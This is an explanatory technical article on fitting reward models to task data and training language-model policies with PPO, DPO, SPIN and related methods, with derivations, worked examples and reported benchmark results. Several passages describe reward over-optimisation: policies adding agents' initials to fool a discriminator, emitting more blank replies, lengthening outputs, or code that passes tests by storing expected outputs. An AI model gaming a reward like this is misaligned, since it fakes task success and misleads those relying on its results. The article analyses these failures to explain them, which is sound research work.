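# Training a policy with PPO against a reward model fitted to task data instead of human preference labels

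## What it means to train against a reward model fitted to task data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Instead of learning from human comparisons, the second model can learn from records that many tasks already produce, such as worked examples, answers marked right or wrong, software test results or logs of what users clicked.

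A firm might have 50,000 past replies from its support desk, each stored with the customer's ticket and a label of "resolved" or "not resolved". The firm wants a language model that resolves more tickets. It could train the model on only the resolved replies using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which maximises the likelihood of example outputs. But this ignores every failed reply and trains the model to imitate the typical successful reply, when a better one may exist.

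Alternatively, the firm can fit a *reward model*, which takes a ticket and a reply and returns a number that is higher when, judging from the archive, the reply is more likely to resolve the ticket. The language model becomes the *policy*, a probability distribution over replies given a ticket. During training, the policy produces a new reply to a ticket (a *rollout*), the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm raises the probability of replies that score well. No customer reads the rollout, so the score is a guess, based on other replies, about whether it would have resolved the ticket. For that reason, the firm also keeps a *reference model*, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage, and penalises the policy for drifting from it.

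### The preference pipeline and its objective

Almost all of this method comes from training on human preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used what became the standard sequence: SFT on demonstrations, then a reward model fitted to people's rankings of outputs, then reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the scale as roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The support archive has about as many inputs. An important difference is that InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, while the archive holds one reply per ticket.

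To turn comparisons into numbers, the standard pipeline uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every output $y$ for an input $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$\Pr(\text{the person prefers } y_1) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

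A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices come out as likely as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the other, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The policy $\pi$ then trains on a second objective, which weighs the reward against the distance from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

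$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, which limits over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the outputs have stopped improving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the penalty also preserves some variety, since a policy trained on reward alone could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

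This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a fixed input, the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

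Suppose the reference model answers a ticket with a polite apology 90% of the time and with repair instructions 10% of the time, and the reward model scores these replies 0.3 and 0.8. The optimal policy sends the instructions 23% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and 94% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. A reply that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score, because the optimal policy only reweights replies the reference model could already produce. In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible reply, so PPO approaches the optimal policy by sampling.

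Some tickets are easy to resolve, so the support firm's reward model could predict "resolved" rather well by reading the ticket and ignoring the reply. Its accuracy would look respectable, but it would give the policy no reason to change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the input leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the best policy under such a reward is the reference model itself. Unlike marks on single replies, comparisons between outputs for the same input avoid this problem, because the input's difficulty cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

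Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same objective and skips the reward model. Write $s_\pi(x,y)=\beta\,[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ for how far the policy has raised an output's log-probability above the reference model's, scaled by $\beta$. Solving the formula for the optimum for the reward shows that the reward equals $s_{\pi^*}(x,y)$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley-Terry loss and the awkward $Z(x)$ terms cancel, so the policy is the only thing left to train. The loss is then

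$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w)-s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Training needs only a file of pairs, not rollouts. But the cancellation requires each pair to contain two outputs for the same input, and an archive with one reply per ticket contains no such pairs.

### Where the labels come from

Nothing in the KL-regularised objective depends on how anyone obtained $r$. The support firm can therefore keep the objective, the reference model and PPO, and change one step: the labels that the reward model learns from. Writing $z=1$ for "resolved" and $z=0$ for "not resolved", it replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier,

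$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[z\log\sigma(r(x,y)) + (1-z)\log(1-\sigma(r(x,y)))\big]$$

and carries on as before. Lambert files models of this type under "outcome reward models" and notes that each sample carries its own label, with no need for a partner. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, treat preferences, correctness labels and demonstrations as different evidence for the same thing, a reward function that nobody wrote down.

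| Records | What one record holds | What the reward model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels, for comparison | An input, two or more outputs, a person's choice | Score the chosen output higher |
| Demonstrations | An input and one output, treated as good | Score the demonstration above other outputs, often the policy's own |
| Correctness labels and test results | An input, an output, pass or fail | Predict a pass |
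| Usage logs | An input, an output, what people did next | Predict the behaviour, or rank outputs by it |

The support archive belongs in the last row if classified by where its data came from, and in the third if classified by how the data is structured. Demonstrations are an exception because they contain no failures, and training a reward model requires examples that should score low.

The modern comparison method was developed partly because demonstrations are not always available. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argued that this does not directly work where people cannot perform the behaviour themselves, as with a robot that has many joints and a very unhuman body. People can still recognise the behaviour, so human raters compared video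 clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to train a backflip in simulation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, training a version of GPT-2 using PPO with a KL penalty. Rewards learned from existing text were already in use, and they tried one too, a classifier fitted to Amazon reviews that scored how positive a continuation of a book passage sounded. Human judges preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the policy trained on the classifier 77% of the time. This probably counts against that classifier more than against task data in general, since it had learned from product reviews and was scoring a different kind of writing.

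### Two senses of "static"

Descriptions of this kind of training often use the word "static", which can refer to the dataset or the reward model. A *static dataset* is collected once, before training, and is not extended with new labels. A *frozen reward model* keeps the same parameters while the policy trains. The support firm's plan has both, as does much preference-based training. Rafailov and colleagues assume a fixed set of comparisons in their account of the pipeline, and Sun and van der Schaar describe the learned reward model as frozen before PPO begins.

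A reward model can keep changing even when the dataset is fixed. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe an algorithm that alternates between two updates, using a fixed set of demonstrations and no new labels. It first samples outputs from the current policy and refits the reward model to score the demonstrations higher than those outputs. Then it trains the policy on the refitted reward and repeats both steps.

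The reward model can also be frozen while the dataset keeps growing. For example, the support desk adds closed tickets to its archive every day while the policy trains for two weeks against a reward model fitted to last month's records.

Christiano and colleagues fixed neither the dataset nor the reward model. Their raters kept judging new behaviour while the policy trained, and the reward model kept updating, which they found stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues compared an offline version, in which they collected all the labels at the start, with an online version, in which they kept gathering labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrained the reward model 19 more times. Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but the two policies came out about even at continuing a text in a given style. The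 harm from keeping the dataset and reward model fixed therefore seems to depend on the task. The experiment cannot separate the effect of fixing one from the effect of fixing the other, because the online version changed both together.

With task data, it is often possible to refit the reward model when collecting fresh labels is not. An annotator can judge any output at any time for a fee, but a new support reply gets a true "resolved" or "not resolved" label only if the firm sends it to a customer.

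### What falls outside

A program that checks answers can take the place of a learned reward model in the training loop, but it isn't fitted to data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a function returns a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Lambert gives the example of a sum whose answer is 77, where a short script extracts the final number from the output and compares it with 77. For code, the script runs unit tests. The script applies the same rule to every output, however strange, whereas a reward model has to extrapolate to outputs unlike its training data. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, partly because verifiable rewards are less prone to over-optimisation. That reason for dropping the penalty does not apply to a learned reward model.

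Test results can supply the reward directly or serve as training data for a reward model. A software team that runs its tests on every rollout is using a checker. If the team instead fits a model to old test results and uses it to score code without running it, it has a reward model fitted to task data, and the rewards will include that model's prediction errors.

A reward model can be fitted to task data with the same loss used for human preferences. Lambert notes that a developer who trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem still gets a Bradley-Terry model. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach at Meta. Where two versions of an advertisement differed only in their text, they marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model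 to these pairs, and ran PPO with a KL penalty. This is training on task data because the labels came from logged clicks rather than annotators' rankings. They place the method somewhere between RLHF and verifiable rewards, and suggest it for other work with a measurable outcome, such as customer support agents.

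## Making a reward out of demonstrations

Suppose the support firm had no "resolved" labels, only 10,000 replies from its most experienced agents. A yes-or-no classifier would learn nothing useful from them, because every example is labelled "good" and the reward model can push the loss towards its minimum by giving any reply a huge score. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot be computed without losing outputs to compare with these replies.

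The missing low-scoring examples usually come from a language model. The firm runs its own policy on each ticket and trains the reward model to score the policy's replies below the agents' replies. This requires only computing time, but the labels then record who wrote a reply, which is a rough stand-in for how good it is. Some of the policy's replies will be as good as the agent's, and a few will be better.

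### Separating demonstrations from samples

A *discriminator* is a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from a model's samples. The idea came to reinforcement learning from image generation. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a policy learns to produce behaviour that a discriminator misclassifies as an expert's. The survey by Sun and van der Schaar groups this method with several others that differ only in how they measure the distance between expert and policy.

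For a given ticket $x$, let $\pi_E(y\mid x)$ be the probability that an expert writes reply $y$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the sampled model does. The discriminator outputs $D(x,y)$, its estimate of the chance that $y$ is a demonstration. With equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log(1-D(x,y))]$$

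Each possible reply contributes $\pi_E\log D + q\log(1-D)$ to this sum, and a flexible enough discriminator can maximise every contribution separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi_E/D = q/(1-D)$, so

$$D^*(x,y)=\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x)+q(y\mid x)}, \qquad r(x,y)=\log\frac{D^*(x,y)}{1-D^*(x,y)}=\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

The reward is the log-odds that the reply is a demonstration. A neural classifier computes this number just before the sigmoid that turns it into a probability, so the reward model is the classifier without the sigmoid. The numbers of samples and demonstrations don't need to be equal, because an imbalance only shifts every reward by the same constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. For example, three samples per demonstration would lower every reward by $\ln 3$.

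Say the experts open with a diagnostic question 60% of the time and the policy does so 20% of the time. The discriminator gives such a reply a 75% chance of being a demonstration, and the reply's reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. All other replies together make up 40% of the experts' replies and 80% of the policy's, so their reward is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$.

Now train the policy on this reward, with its starting point as the reference model. The KL-regularised objective has its optimum at

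$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\; q(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ the $q$ cancels and the policy matches the experts, with probability $0.2\times 3=0.6$ for the question and $0.8\times 0.5=0.4$ for everything else. With $\beta=0.5$ the ratios are squared, so the weights become $0.2\times 9=1.8$ and $0.8\times 0.25=0.2$, and the policy asks the question 90% of the time. A heavier penalty, $\beta=2$, lowers that to 38%. With no penalty and a frozen reward, the policy would ask every time.

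We can't determine from the demonstrations alone whether 90% is an improvement. If good agents ask the question and the other 40% of their replies are lapses, 90% is better than matching the demonstrated 60%. But if the other replies are just as good, the policy has lost variety without getting better.

The reward measures how much less often the policy gives a reply than the agents do, which can differ greatly from how good the reply is. Suppose the agents send a blank reply by accident once in 1,000 tickets, and the policy sends one once in 10,000. The blank reply's reward is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, more than twice that of the diagnostic question. At $\beta=1$ this hardly matters, because the optimal policy sends blank replies only as often as the agents do. At $\beta=0.5$ it sends them about once in 200 tickets, five times the agents' rate. A policy can therefore get more reward without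 giving better answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) documents this pattern on reasoning problems.

The exact form of the reward also affects the optimum. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses $\log D$ instead of the log-odds. In the example, this would shrink the reward gap between the two kinds of reply from 1.79 to 0.81 and put the $\beta=1$ optimum at 36%.

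Many systems train the reward model on pairs, with the demonstration as winner and a sample for the same input as loser. Given two replies, one from each source, the odds that $y_1$ is the demonstration are $\frac{\pi_E(y_1)\,q(y_2)}{\pi_E(y_2)\,q(y_1)}$. The Bradley-Terry model sets those odds equal to $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$, so the best score is again $\log(\pi_E/q)$, plus a constant that depends only on the input. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this for a finite set of responses that all have nonzero probability under both sources, and for a score function that can take any value. A real reward model is trained on only a few samples per input and has to generalise from them, so it only approximates this score.

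The reward depends on where the samples come from, because $q$ appears in the formula. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a teacher model gives answer A 80% of the time and its student 20%, which makes the reward for A higher than the reward for B by $\ln 16\approx 2.77$. If half the samples instead come from earlier students that gave A half the time, the difference falls to 2.01. A discriminator fitted to the starting policy goes out of date as the policy changes, so methods such as those in Chi, Wu and colleagues' *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) keep updating it during training.

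### Self-play without a separate reward model

The same formula underlies SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN has no separate discriminator. It pairs each demonstration, as the preferred response, with an output from the current model, and trains a new model on those pairs using a loss of the same form as DPO's. The new model then supplies the rejected outputs for the next round. Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal next model under this loss is the current one multiplied by $(\pi_E/q)^{1/\lambda}$ and rescaled, where their $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$.

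So the numbers for the diagnostic question carry over, but repeating the update can make the policy oscillate. At $\beta=0.5$, the first round raises the policy's probability of asking the question from 20% to 90%. The question is then over-represented, so its reward turns negative and the second round returns the probability to 20%. With two kinds of reply, each exact update multiplies the gap between the policy's log-odds and the experts' by $1-1/\beta$, which shrinks the gap only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. Real training takes partial steps and may never swing this far, but the arithmetic is consistent with Chen and colleagues' advice to raise $\lambda$ for stability as the model nears its target.

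The SPIN experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by OpenAI's chat models. Using 50,000 of the same prompts, SPIN raised the average score on the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that a strong language model grades out of ten, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Extra epochs of ordinary SFT added less than one point to the leaderboard average. The first round of SPIN did about as well as DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, and the second did better. The leaderboard gains shrank with each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32 and then towards zero, as expected of a method that only aims to match a fixed distribution of demonstrations.

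### Finding the reward that best explains the demonstrations

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning avoids treating the samples as bad. It looks for the reward function whose optimal policy would have been most likely to produce the demonstrations. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, write this as two nested problems. The outer one chooses the reward parameters $\theta$, and the inner one finds the best policy for that reward:

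$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The inner problem is the usual KL-regularised objective with $\beta=1$, so its solution is already known: $\log\pi_\theta = \log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r_\theta - \log Z_\theta$. The first term doesn't contain $\theta$. Differentiating the last one gives

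$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)}{Z_\theta(x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

and the gradient of the whole problem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

Each update to the reward model raises the reward on demonstrations and lowers it on the policy's outputs. When the experts and the policy produce a reply equally often, the two effects cancel, so a good reply does not lose reward just because the policy produced it.

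In the diagnostic question example, the reward starts at zero everywhere, so the policy matches the reference and asks the question 20% of the time. The gradient is $0.6-0.2=0.4$ on the question's score and $-0.4$ on the alternative's. The scores move apart until the policy asks 60% of the time, where the gap between them is $\ln 6\approx 1.79$. This is the same gap the discriminator produced, $\ln 3-\ln 0.5$.

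If the reward model is flexible enough, the best policy is the experts' distribution. SFT also trains the policy towards that distribution, and is much simpler. Any advantage over SFT must come from how the reward model generalises from limited data or from training the policy on its own outputs, the two explanations Zeng and colleagues suggest.

They also prove a bound on the error that comes from having finitely many demonstrations. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves it. It is loose for text because it also scales with the range of log-probabilities that the reference model can give to a whole output. With 10,000 demonstrations and a range of 200, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the average log-likelihood is within 2.7 of its true value, which is a factor of 15 in probability. The bound also applies only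 to a reward function chosen before seeing the demonstrations, whereas training fits the reward function to them.

Computing the exact gradient would require finding the optimal policy again for every small change in the reward. The practical algorithm instead alternates between training the policy for a while with PPO or another optimiser and refitting the reward model. Each refit uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the demonstration as the winner and a fresh sample for the same input as the loser.

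The Bradley-Terry loss pushes in the same direction as the exact gradient, but weights each pair by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the demonstration's lead in reward. A tied pair has weight 0.5 and a pair with a lead of 3 has weight about 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs where the demonstration's lead is small or negative.

If both steps were solved exactly, the refitted reward would be flat once the policy matched the demonstrations. The optimal policy for a flat reward is the reference model, so the next round would erase everything the policy had learned. Following the exact gradient avoids this because its small updates accumulate in $\theta$. In the experiments, each reward model trained for one epoch, and the dialogue runs continued from the previous round's policy.

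### What the alternating algorithm achieved

Zeng and colleagues ran PPO on one task, summarising Reddit posts. Their policy had 1 billion parameters, and the demonstrations were 10,000 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A GPT-4 model judged the policy's summaries better than the larger model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% of the time after the alternating rounds. The reward model also agreed more often with human preference labels it had never trained on.

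This is a gain over SFT on the same data, but the large model that wrote the demonstrations had been trained by RLHF on human preference labels. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can recover some of the labels' benefit from demonstrations they had already shaped. It is weaker evidence that ordinary human writing would work as well.

The PPO runs also differed from the theory in using $\beta=0.05$, while the derivation has $\beta=1$. If the reward model had learned the true log ratio between demonstrations and samples, the optimal policy would have raised the ratio itself to the power of 20. The policy presumably stayed near the demonstrations because the reward model was only approximate and training was short.

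The dialogue experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraChat, and replaced PPO with online DPO to save memory. For each prompt, the policy wrote 32 replies, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained on the best and worst as a pair. These runs therefore test the reward model but give little evidence about how PPO would behave with it. Zeng and colleagues ran SPIN from the same starting model for comparison. They also tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. SPIN has no reward model, so they used the log-probability ratio that DPO treats as a reward.

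| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | RewardBench average (%) | RewardBench safety part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.37 | 55.9 | 62.2 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 | 43.8 | 61.7 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| Alternating algorithm, round 1 | 6.33 | 68.5 | 50.2 |
| Alternating algorithm, round 2 | 6.60 | 69.8 | 48.9 |

The policy improved on MT-Bench in both rounds, and the reward model's average on RewardBench rose by 14 points. Most of that gain came from ordinary chat, where accuracy rose from 37% to 80%. On the safety questions, accuracy fell to 48.9%, slightly below chance. UltraChat consists mainly of helpful answers, so the reward model probably had little chance to learn that a refusal can be the better reply. The average alone would have hidden this drop, and a policy optimized heavily against such a reward might become more willing to answer dangerous requests.

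SPIN's collapse in round 2 is harder to interpret, since Chen and colleagues reported steady gains over four rounds. The two teams started from different checkpoints, and one failed run by a competing team isn't enough to tell whether the method is fragile. One clear benefit of a separate reward model here is that the developer can test it before training the policy further.

### When the discriminator learns who wrote the text

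Experts and models write differently in many ways unrelated to quality. If the firm's agents sign every reply with their initials, a discriminator can reach almost perfect accuracy by detecting the initials. The policy then learns to add initials to its replies without resolving any more tickets.

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), an early attempt to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models, used demonstrations from GPT-4 to train much smaller models. Sun and van der Schaar argued that a discriminator trained to tell GPT-4's outputs from a small model's would pick up on GPT-4's choice of verbs and formatting. Comparing GPT-4 with the small model after SFT would make this worse, because SFT removes much of the difference in quality and leaves the discriminator with little except style.

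Their solution was to leave the demonstrations out of the discriminator's training data. They first ran SFT on the demonstrations, then used outputs from the SFT model as positive examples and outputs from the same model before SFT as negative ones. Because both sets come from nearly the same model, they differ mostly in what SFT taught it. Some of those differences will still be surface habits. For example, a model trained on signed replies learns to sign its own.

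The evaluation used best-of-n selection, which samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It did not include training a policy with PPO. Of the three reward models built from demonstrations, the one with SFT outputs as positive examples did best. With GPT-4 as judge, its selections on a helpfulness task beat the plain SFT model's outputs 93% of the time and lost 3%. Against selections by a reward model fitted to preference labels, they won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness, and won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so it was to some extent judging similarity to its own writing, which may have inflated the results for the reward model built from them.

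### A reward with no extra training

By the discriminator formula, the ideal reward in that design is the log ratio of two probabilities: the SFT model's and the original model's. Both are language models that the developer already has, and either can report the probability of any text. There is no need to estimate the ratio with a classifier. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, compute it directly:

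$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

PPO then trains the policy, starting from the SFT model. The reward is high for outputs that SFT made more likely, and the policy can train on any prompt, even one without a demonstration.

It may seem odd to train the SFT model on a reward made from the SFT model. The optimum of the objective shows what happens. With the SFT model as the reference,

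$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

PPO further raises the probability of whatever SFT made more likely. If the base model asks the diagnostic question 20% of the time and the SFT model asks it 60% of the time, the optimal policy asks it 90% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.5$. Only an infinitely strong penalty would keep the rate at 60%. If the base model were the reference instead, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ would be the SFT model.

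Going further makes sense when SFT has stopped short of the experts' behaviour. Suppose the experts ask 60% of the time but the SFT model, trained on few demonstrations, has reached 40%. The optimum at $\beta=1$ is 64%, much closer to the experts' rate. Going further also magnifies mistakes. If SFT has raised the rate of invented order numbers from 1% to 3%, the optimum at $\beta=1$ is about 9%. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that the reward depends on good demonstrations and an SFT stage that hasn't overfitted, and that it generalises poorly when the base model is small.

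They set $\beta$ to 0.2 or 0.5, which puts the optimum far past the SFT model. But they used a learning rate of only $5\times10^{-8}$ and trained for only two or three passes over the prompts, so the policy probably got only part of the way there.

For Mistral-7B, they ran SFT on TULU-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 instruction examples, and then PPO on prompts from a different dataset. Averaged over four benchmarks covering instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and conversation, SFT scored 29.96, one round of SPIN 28.29 and the new method 32.43. Extending SFT from two epochs to six lowered its average to 24.22, mainly because mathematics scores fell, so longer training on the demonstrations does not explain the new method's gain.

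Nearly all of the gain came from instruction following and conversation, while mathematics and science scores hardly changed. On the conversation benchmark, the raw win rate rose from 4.60% to 13.23%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 8.95% to 12.47%. Longer replies probably account for part of the raw gain.

The reward is biased towards longer outputs. When the SFT model writes a token, the expected log ratio for that token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so a longer output gets more reward on average. Zhang and colleagues saw this problem when they gave the reward token by token, and the policy wrote longer and longer outputs. Giving the whole sum at the end of the output stopped the growth. They attribute the problem to positive rewards accumulating over many tokens, but those rewards add up to the same sum that they later gave at the end. The change more likely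 worked by altering how PPO divides credit among tokens, and the reward is still biased towards length.

On Llama-3-8B, they also compared the method with PPO against a public reward model that other researchers had fitted to preference data. On the instruction-following benchmark, under the looser of two scoring methods, SFT scored 28.42, PPO with the preference reward model 31.06, and PPO with the log-ratio reward 41.49. The gap is large, but they tried only one preference reward model and trained against it for two passes over the prompts, compared with three for their own. On the science questions, accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.67% after SFT to 18.30% after PPO with the log-ratio reward.

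## Making a reward out of correct answers, test results and clicks

The data for many tasks includes failures as well as successes, so the reward model can learn to predict the recorded result, such as whether an answer was marked correct, a test passed or a user clicked. The developer then doesn't have to treat the policy's own outputs as the bad examples.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

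The usual loss is cross-entropy, the yes-or-no classifier loss from the support example. The predicted probability that a solution is correct is $p=\sigma(r)$. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 for a right solution and 2.30 for a wrong one. The derivative of the loss with respect to $r$ is $p-z$, where $z$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, so confident mistakes change the model most.

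The score can come from a new output layer that returns a single number, or from words the language model already has. To use words, the developer adds a question such as "Is this solution correct?" and trains the model to continue with YES or NO. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and each token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. Looking only at the two answers gives

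$$p=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{YES}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{YES}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{NO}}}}=\sigma(\ell_{\text{YES}}-\ell_{\text{NO}})$$

The difference between the logits therefore serves as $r$. For example, logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.82. The developer can read both logits without sampling any text, and can train the model with ordinary language-modelling code.

School mathematics made this kind of training well known. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. They marked each solution by its final answer alone and trained a "verifier" on the results. They used squared error as the verifier's loss and found that using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference. They stopped fine-tuning the model that generated solutions after two passes over the problems,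 because longer training made its samples too similar to be very useful for training the verifier.

The verifier picked the best of 100 solutions to each test problem and wasn't used to train a policy. This was enough for a 6-billion-parameter model to slightly outperform a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. PPO also searches for high scores, so it carries the same risk.

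They also noticed that a small verifier worked well with a large model writing the solutions, and suspected that the verifier relied more on coarse cues than on checking the argument. The labels allow this, because a solution with two errors that cancel out still counts as correct. Test results have the same weakness, since a program that only stores the expected outputs of three tests will pass all three.

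### Scoring each step

One label at the end of a long solution doesn't show which step went wrong. A *step-level* reward model, usually called a process reward model, scores each step separately, but paying people to label every step is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gets step labels from the final answers instead.

Math-Shepherd cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model, the "completer", finish it eight times. If six of the eight completions reach the known answer, the step's *soft* label is 0.75. Its *hard* label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the next step contains an arithmetic slip and only one completion still reaches the answer. The soft label drops to 0.125, but the hard label stays at 1 even though the step is wrong.

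The soft label is imprecise with few completions. With eight, a label of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.15. The hard label depends heavily on the number of completions. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time from some step, the step has a 34% chance of a positive label with four completions, 57% with eight and more than 99% with 64. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

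They used hard labels anyway, because these let them train the reward model to predict one of two reserved tokens, "has potential" or "no potential", much like the YES and NO method. They then ran PPO with a reward at the end of every step. For comparison, they also ran PPO with an outcome reward model, which scores only the whole solution, and trained the policy with SFT on its own correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Cobbe and colleagues released, and on MATH, which is harder.

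| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| SFT on its own correct solutions | 79.0 | 29.9 | 68.5 | 19.9 |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| PPO, step-level reward model | 84.1 | 33.0 | 73.2 | 21.6 |

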